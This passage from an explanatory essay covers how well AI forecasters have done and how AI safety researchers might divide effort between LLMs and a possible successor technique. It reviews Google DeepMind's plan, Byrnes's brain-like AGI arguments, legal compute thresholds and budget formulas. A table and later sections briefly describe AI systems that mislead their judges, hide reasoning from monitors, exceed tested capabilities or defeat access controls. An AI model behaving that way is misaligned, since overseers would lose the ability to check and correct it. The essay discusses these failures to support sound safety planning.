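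Several of the forecasters graded themselves. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*, which they had helped write, and their result depends on how they averaged the predictions. Averaging by category put progress at 58 to 66% of the scenario's pace, while individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the group's published graph, which contained an error. Lifland also decided how questions resolved in an AI Digest contest that his colleagues had entered. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, he kept his own name off the leaderboard for that reason. These forecasters published their data and reported their misses, which makes their grades easier to check, but an outside grader might have made different choices.

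Accuracy over a year or two is also weak evidence of who is right about the next twenty. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted the 2025 results about equally well. The AI Futures Project notes that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030, the group's median date, but that accuracy supports the later dates equally well. People can agree on next year's scores but disagree about how much those scores have to do with replacing human workers.

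The 2022 tournament gave a similar result for risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of existential risk by 2100. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said that AGI exists and how many people in rich countries are working or looking for work. Researchers will then be able to compare accuracy over three years with accuracy over eight for the first time.

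## Planning AI safety work for a possible change of technique

AI safety researchers have to choose which systems to study before they know which technique will produce AGI. Methods built for LLMs may be useless for whatever replaces LLMs. Researchers could instead develop methods for a system that nobody has invented, but those methods are hard to test and may never be needed.

### Google DeepMind's assumption

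Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), assumes that the current paradigm will remain the main way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future. It defines the paradigm broadly, as scaling up computing and data, using learning and search to turn these into abilities, and continuing to find algorithms that use them more efficiently. This definition covers LLMs, agents that use tools, and AlphaGo, which combined learning with a search through possible moves.

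The assumption could fail if progress stalled or if another technique took over. Shah and colleagues give two reasons to doubt a stall. The computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and better algorithms have halved the computing that a language model needs for a given performance about every eight months. They rely on an Epoch AI analysis of whether electricity, chips, data and the time a network needs for each training step will limit further growth in computing. It found that a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030. Shah and colleagues are less certain that the extra computing will keep improving models' abilities.

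Shah and colleagues cite the current paradigm's long lead in money and skills as a reason to doubt that another will take over. Companies have built data centres for it and universities have trained people in it. As long as it keeps improving, investors have little reason to fund a risky alternative, and Shah and colleagues know of none that comes close. They acknowledge, however, that the reward for finding a cheaper approach grows as training becomes more expensive, that science has had many paradigm shifts, and that they cannot know about everything in development.

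These arguments are strongest for the five years to 2030, the period for which the team felt able to estimate the inputs. The argument about money is also stronger evidence about where most researchers will work than about whether a small group could find a better technique.

If progress stalled, much of the planned research would lose its relevance, but so would the dangers it addresses. But many of the plans would no longer be appropriate if a new technique took over, and the company says it would then have to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach. It accepts this risk because it thinks powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. It therefore wants an "anytime" approach, made up of measures that developers could quickly add to existing training methods. Shah and colleagues also recommend some slower research that depends less on present methods, such as the mathematical theory of goal-directed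 systems and ways of proving that software behaves as intended.

The definition is so broad that the assumption could hold while the methods built on it fail. Shah and colleagues give copies of human minds and systems that make little use of learning as examples of a rival paradigm. A system that learned continually from experience, as Sutton wants, would probably count as a continuation of the current one. But the plan does not directly address "goal drift", in which a system's concepts change so much while it is running that its goals change too, which could undo its safety training. The team set this problem aside because current models learn too little in use, and suspected that stronger learning of this kind would need a significant change of architecture.

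### Known techniques or brain-like AGI

In November 2016, before OpenAI had released its first GPT model, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made an early case for concentrating on known techniques. He used the term "prosaic AGI" for AGI that people build without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He expected developers to train it by reinforcement learning, and claimed only that the probability of prosaic AGI was above 10%.

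Although Christiano was very unsure that AGI would be prosaic, he had several reasons for giving that possibility the largest share of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Researchers could start immediately, because they could already write programs that might become prosaic AGI with enough computing power. Whatever AGI people eventually built would probably use some of the same techniques, so part of the work would carry over. Research was also more valuable if AI came soon, and AI that came soon was more likely to use a known technique. He guessed that an hour of work might be worth ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later.

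He also argued that there is a limit to how much researchers lose by not knowing the design in advance. Suppose there are four equally likely designs, and each needs a completely different safety method. A researcher who picks one has a one-in-four chance of being right, so knowing the answer would make her at most four times as productive. This limit is reassuring when there are only a few candidates and researchers can list them, but it is of little use for a design that nobody has thought of.

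Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, wants more preparation for AGI that is not prosaic. Byrnes (2024), in *What’s the problem & Why work on it now?*, divides possible AGIs into prosaic, brain-like and other. A brain-like AGI would use the main ingredients of human intelligence, whether its developers copied them from the brain or reinvented them. He compares the three categories to guesses someone in 1870 might have made about whether a future flying machine would resemble a bird, an airship or neither. The aeroplane turned out to have features of both and many new ones. Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI is much more likely than not, but wants people to prepare for all three.

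Byrnes gives three reasons for starting early. Safety findings can influence which kind of AGI people try to build, but only before they commit to one. Nobody knows how long the research will take. And researchers can take decades to accept a correct argument, as geologists did with plate tectonics. But he concedes that if prosaic AGI is about five years away, there is almost certainly no need to work on the brain-like kind. His disagreement with Google DeepMind is therefore largely about whether LLMs can reach AGI. He thinks they never will. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he guesses that brain-like superintelligence will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but says it could come earlier or later than that.

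In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that safety work would start too late if it waited for a promising successor to appear. He expects that once a brain-like system does anything impressive, developers will need at most about 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. That might take two years, or it might happen within a single training run. He also guesses that one gaming graphics chip would be enough to train a human-level system, so tens of thousands of groups could do it.

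He thinks LLMs get nearly all their ability from imitating human writing, which makes them useful early but limits how far they can go. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, so most of the difficulty would come before it was useful. He compares it to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, and going far beyond it took little more.

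The human brain shows that a learning algorithm very different from an LLM can produce general intelligence, but not that the algorithm is simple, that anyone will find it soon or that it would run on one chip. One reader objected that neuroscientists have long searched for the brain's central algorithm without success, so if LLMs stall, there is little reason to expect a replacement within ten years. Another replied that the price of a training run using as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime had only recently fallen to about $200,000, and might fall to $30,000 in five years, which would let far more people experiment. A third noted that several newer network designs match the transformer without substantially beating it, which suggests that they share a bottleneck.

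Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake. His counterexamples include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which had stayed open despite a million-dollar prize. Anthropic's LLM Claude helped to find the computer-checked proof of the hypothesis in November 2026. This is evidence against his expectation that LLMs will contribute to the next technique only as ordinary research tools, like search engines.

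### What each safety method depends on

Christiano expected much of the safety work on known techniques to carry over to other kinds of AGI, while Byrnes sees hardly any overlap between safety for LLMs and safety for brain-like AGI. Each can be right about different methods, because some methods depend on how a system works and others depend mainly on what it does.

| Safety method | What it relies on | What could make it fail |
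|---|---|---|
| Reading a model's written reasoning | The important reasoning happens in language people can follow | A system that plans without words |
| Interpretability tools for a particular network | The network's internal structure stays as researchers mapped it | A new architecture, or learning during use |
| Capability tests | Abilities stay close to what they were during the test | A system that works out later what it failed to do in the test |
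| Using AI to check AI | One system can explain another's mistakes to a person | A system that cannot explain itself or misleads its judges |
| Guarding a model's weights (its learned settings) | Rivals cannot easily train an equally capable model | Very cheap training |
| Restricting and monitoring actions | The operator controls what the system can reach | A system able to defeat the controls, or an operator who does not use them |
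| Incident reporting | Someone notices the harm and has a reason to report it | A legal definition that leaves the system out |

Reading a model's reasoning is the most fragile method in the table. LLMs can reason in text because developers trained them on text, and a successor might not reason that way. Even a modified LLM could do more of its reasoning in internal calculations that nobody can read.

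Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, would partly transfer to a new design. A general method for finding concepts might still work, but a map of one model's concepts would not. Byrnes doubts that interpretability alone could make a brain-like AGI safe. Researchers might fail to understand some of its concepts, just as a good salesperson cannot fully explain how he persuades people. If each concept needed careful study, nobody could check millions of them. The system would also keep changing as it learned, and a company that kept pausing its AI to inspect it could lose to a less careful competitor.

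Learning during use also weakens capability tests. Google DeepMind expects some systems to qualify as safe because tests show that they could not cause severe harm even if they tried. That finding can remain valid for an LLM with fixed weights until someone gives the model better tools or finds a better way of using it, but it might be out of date within a week for a system that learns every day. Developers could repeat the tests on a schedule, but they might not know how fast the system learns, and therefore how often to test it.

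Some security measures would carry over to a new technique, and others might not. Shah and colleagues propose treating an AI as an untrusted insider, giving it access only to what its task requires and recording what it does. Banks do much the same with their employees without knowing how their brains work. Guarding the weights might not carry over, because it only helps if a thief could not cheaply train a similar model. Shah and colleagues say their measures against misuse assume that dangerous abilities will appear in models from a few central developers. That assumption fails if Byrnes is right about the gaming chip.

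### Legal definitions

Laws can also depend on technique. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines usually treat a model as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers of models with "high-impact capabilities" have additional duties, and the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million.

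A successor that needs little computing to train could fall far below all these limits. Byrnes thinks a human-level system would need a thousandth of the computing that developers used to train LLMs in 2022. If those LLMs took about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the successor would take 10<sup>21</sup>, which is a hundredth of the lower European threshold and a hundred-thousandth of California's. A system that only controlled robots might also not meet the European criterion on output, however much computing its developer used.

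The European rules partly allow for this. The guidelines call their test indicative, so a model that fails it can still count as general-purpose if it is competent at a wide range of tasks. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk without relying on the computing threshold. SB 53 has no equivalent exception. Its duty to report serious incidents applies only to frontier models, so it would not require a small company to report losing control of a cheap but powerful successor. From 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but changing them would still take new legislation.

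Rules based on dangerous capabilities depend less on technique. Under Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, the company tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, and adds protections if it could. A successor built with a different technique would still cross the threshold for protections if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

A regulator can apply a capability threshold only to systems that someone has tested, whereas a developer can estimate how much computing power a system will need before training begins. A sensible rule could automatically require testing from developers who use large amounts of computing power, and also cover any system that shows a dangerous ability, whatever its size. That would still miss a small developer who ran no tests and told nobody. Byrnes expects regulation to help only slightly, because it would have to reach researchers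 who experiment with small models and publish their code.

### Dividing a budget between techniques

A simple model shows how much effort should go to the present technique. Let p be the chance that the present technique is the one that matters, x the share of the budget spent on it, and t the share of that work that would carry over to a successor. If the present technique matters, the useful work is x. If a successor matters, the useful work is the 1 − x spent on successors plus the tx that carries over.

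Suppose also that each doubling of useful work brings the same benefit, which makes the returns logarithmic. The planner then chooses x to maximise:

p ln(x) + (1 − p) ln(1 − x + tx)

At the best value of x, moving a little money either way brings no gain:

p/x = (1 − p)(1 − t) / (1 − (1 − t)x)

Rearranging gives x = p/(1 − t), capped at 100%. If p is 70%, the present technique should get 70% of the budget if nothing carries over, 87.5% if a fifth does, and the whole budget if half does.

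The three forecasters who estimated the chance of AGI by 2045 would divide the money very differently. Here p is the share of each forecaster's total probability that came from LLMs, whereas in the earlier formula it was the chance that LLMs succeed.

| Forecaster | p | Share for LLMs if nothing carries over | If a fifth carries over | If half carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 83% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
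| Ben | 10% | 10% | 12% | 19% |
| Cleo | 36% | 36% | 45% | 71% |

Ada and Ben nearly agree about when AGI will arrive, but they would spend their money on almost opposite things. Cleo expects AGI much later than Ben does but would spend a far larger share on LLMs. A forecast date alone is therefore a poor guide to which systems a planner should study.

Work on the present technique should get more money when more of it would carry over to a new technique, because the same work then also covers part of the possibility that the technique changes. This also gives planners a reason to prefer projects that carry over. Better access controls, for example, would protect against both LLMs and many possible successors, so they deserve some preference over an equally useful tool that works only on transformers.

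The model leaves out the possibility that work on successors also helps with LLMs. If a share s of that work does, the best share for the present technique falls to p/(1 − t) − s(1 − p)/(1 − s), as long as this is between 0 and 1. If p is 70% and a fifth of the work carries over in each direction, the present technique should get 80% instead of 87.5%.

Nobody has measured how much safety work would carry over, and overestimating it can do more harm than underestimating it. Suppose p is 70% and a planner spends everything on LLMs, expecting half the work to carry over, but only 2% does. In this model, that mistake is as harmful as losing 44% of the budget. If she instead expects 2% to carry over and spends only 70% on LLMs, but half would have carried over, the mistake is as harmful as losing 16%. This favours keeping some successor research even when the formula gives 100% for LLMs, though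 the size of the difference depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns.

### Waiting for a warning

A planner can spend less on successors now if she will have time to work on them after one appears. Let L be the useful work people could do between the warning and the danger, as a fraction of the present budget. The best share for the present technique becomes p(1 + L)/(1 − t), capped at 100%.

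Suppose the budget covers ten years of work, p is 70% and no work carries over to a successor. With two years' warning, L is 0.2 and the best share for the present technique rises from 70% to 84%. With six months' warning, it rises to about 74%. If the field doubled its spending once a successor appeared, two years' warning would count as four and the best share would be 98%.

Google DeepMind's plan relies on having warning of new risks. Shah and colleagues assume that AI's general abilities will not jump sharply while computing and research effort grow gradually. They therefore expect to see new risks coming, and think protections are easier to design once people know how a dangerous ability arises. This assumption is least secure when the technique changes, because a new technique might produce much greater ability from the same computing. If Byrnes's forecast of zero to two years is right,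 the warning might be almost useless.

They also disagree about whether AI could do the safety research in the time available. Google DeepMind hopes that each generation of well-behaved systems will help make the next one safe. Byrnes thinks that by the time a brain-like system could help with this research, it could invent superintelligence much more easily than it could do the research. He supports using LLMs to prepare, but expects them to be only a convenience.

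Extra money can't speed up every task. A laboratory can hire engineers within months, but training specialists, changing a law or persuading a field that a design is unsafe may take years. If such a task takes five years and the warning is likely to come two years ahead of the change, the work has to start before the warning. Byrnes gives the example of Enrico Fermi, who worked out how to control a nuclear chain reaction before he began building the first one. Work that depends on details of the successor, such as tools for inspecting its network, has to wait. Planners can therefore start with the slow tasks that don't need those details, and keep a few people following possible successors so that the faster work can begin quickly.

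### Early and late arrival

The technique people plan for is connected to the arrival date they plan for, because a successor to LLMs needs time to develop. Someone who prepares only for advanced AI arriving early is therefore preparing mostly for LLMs.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues for "broad timelines", which means spreading probability over many dates and planning for all of them. He thinks the evidence cannot support a narrow range, and that even people known for expecting AI soon have wide ranges. He reads one of Kokotajlo's forecasts as giving transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving before January 2029, 35% in the following four years, 13% in the four years after that, and 24% later. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecasts earlier.

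A forecaster can use these figures to estimate p. Suppose the present technique would be responsible in 95% of cases where AI arrives in the first period, 80% in the second, 50% in the third and 25% after that. These percentages are invented, but they fall over time because a successor would take time to develop. Multiplying each percentage by the chance that AI arrives in that period and adding the results gives a p of about 67%. So even someone who thinks AI will probably arrive by early 2033 would give successors about a one-in-three chance of being responsible.

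Ord argues that founding an organisation, building a movement or doing basic research can be very valuable if AI comes late, even though such projects may take many years to pay off. He estimates that a book has a one-in-five chance of appearing too late to matter, which leaves 80% of its expected value. He also warns that politics, public opinion and AI itself may have changed a great deal by 2035, so plans made for today's world may not work then. He thinks people already working on AI safety have hedged strongly against early arrival, so later arrival needs more attention.

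One critic accepted most of this but still thought most people should concentrate on early arrival. The critic argued that early AI would be more dangerous because people would have had less time to prepare, and that researchers can design better measures for a world that resembles the present one. Work aimed at early arrival also usually remains useful if AI comes late, but the reverse is often not true. The critic gave the full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five.

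A planner can account for the greater danger by giving early dates more weight than their probability alone would justify. If work counts double when AI arrives before 2033, the effective p in the example rises from 67% to 75%. If a fifth of the work carries over, the best share for the present technique rises from 84% to 93%. The extra weight therefore shifts the budget toward the present technique, but some work on successors is still justified unless the weight is very large or much of the work carries over.

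Another critic doubted that people had hedged well even against AI arriving early. Researchers are less likely to solve alignment in time if AI comes soon, so the critic thought too few people were working on slowing it down. Work on slowing AI down could be valuable whichever technique succeeds, but only if it covers more than LLMs. Byrnes complains that campaigns against LLMs can help the researchers trying to replace LLMs, who can say that they dislike LLMs too.

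### Deciding in advance when to reconsider

A plan that covers several possibilities needs a way to shift effort between them. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing in advance which observations would make planners revisit their assumptions. They suggest two such triggers: AI completing software projects that last several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. That share depends on how people measure it, since AI could write most of a laboratory's code while people still chose nearly every experiment.

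Sarma and colleagues also advise basing each decision on the evidence most relevant to it. Safety and security measures should respond to new capabilities, and to whether they change an existing danger, for example by helping hackers more than defenders. Governments can adjust employment policy when they see effects on jobs. Investment in innovation should continue whatever people believe about AI timelines. If AI could transform society in the late 2020s, yearly reviews would be too slow, so they want monitoring that can detect sudden breaks from trends as well as extend the trends. AI companies have the best evidence about automated research, but they may not want to publish it unless their competitors do too.

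Both of those triggers would show that AI is advancing quickly, but not that its technique is changing, because either LLMs or a successor could meet them. Planners who want to notice a change of technique need different signs, though any of these could be misleading.

| Possible sign of a new technique | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| A different kind of system matches leading models with a hundredth of the computing | It may have learned from LLMs' answers, so that its low cost leaves out the cost of training them |
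| A system keeps gaining new skills during use, without retraining | It may only be saving notes and looking them up |
| LLMs stop improving although developers use more computing | The tests may have become too easy to show progress, or companies may be holding back their best models |
| Leading researchers and investors move to other approaches | They may be following a fashion, and a secret project would not show up |
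| Safety tools that worked on several generations of models suddenly fail | Developers may have changed how they train LLMs without changing the basic technique |

The failure of safety tools is probably the most useful of these signs, because it matters whether or not anyone calls the change a paradigm shift. If monitors can no longer follow a model's reasoning, its developer needs other protections, even if the model is still an LLM. Movements of people and money are easier to observe but are weaker evidence. LeCun and Sutton have both started companies to pursue other approaches, which shows what they believe but is little evidence of whether they will succeed.

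One sign should rarely change a plan completely. Suppose a planner gives a successor a 10% chance of taking over within the next few years. She expects a certain sign to appear in 60% of cases where that is about to happen and in 20% of cases where it is not. Seeing the sign raises her estimate to 25%, and a second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to 50%. If a fifth of LLM safety work carries over, the best share for LLMs falls from 100% to 94% after one sign and to 63% after two. Real signs are often connected, since a single impressive demonstration can attract researchers, money and headlines at once, so the second sign usually deserves less weight.

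The absence of signs of a new technique can also mislead. Byrnes expects the next technique to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes dangerous, and to appear first in small, little-noticed experiments. Monitoring only the largest data centres and the best-known models would miss it. Someone would also have to follow the small experiments, repeat the most promising ones and check whether their results improve unusually fast as the systems get bigger. Those checks would help people develop the technique, so whoever runs them would have to decide beforehand which results to publish.
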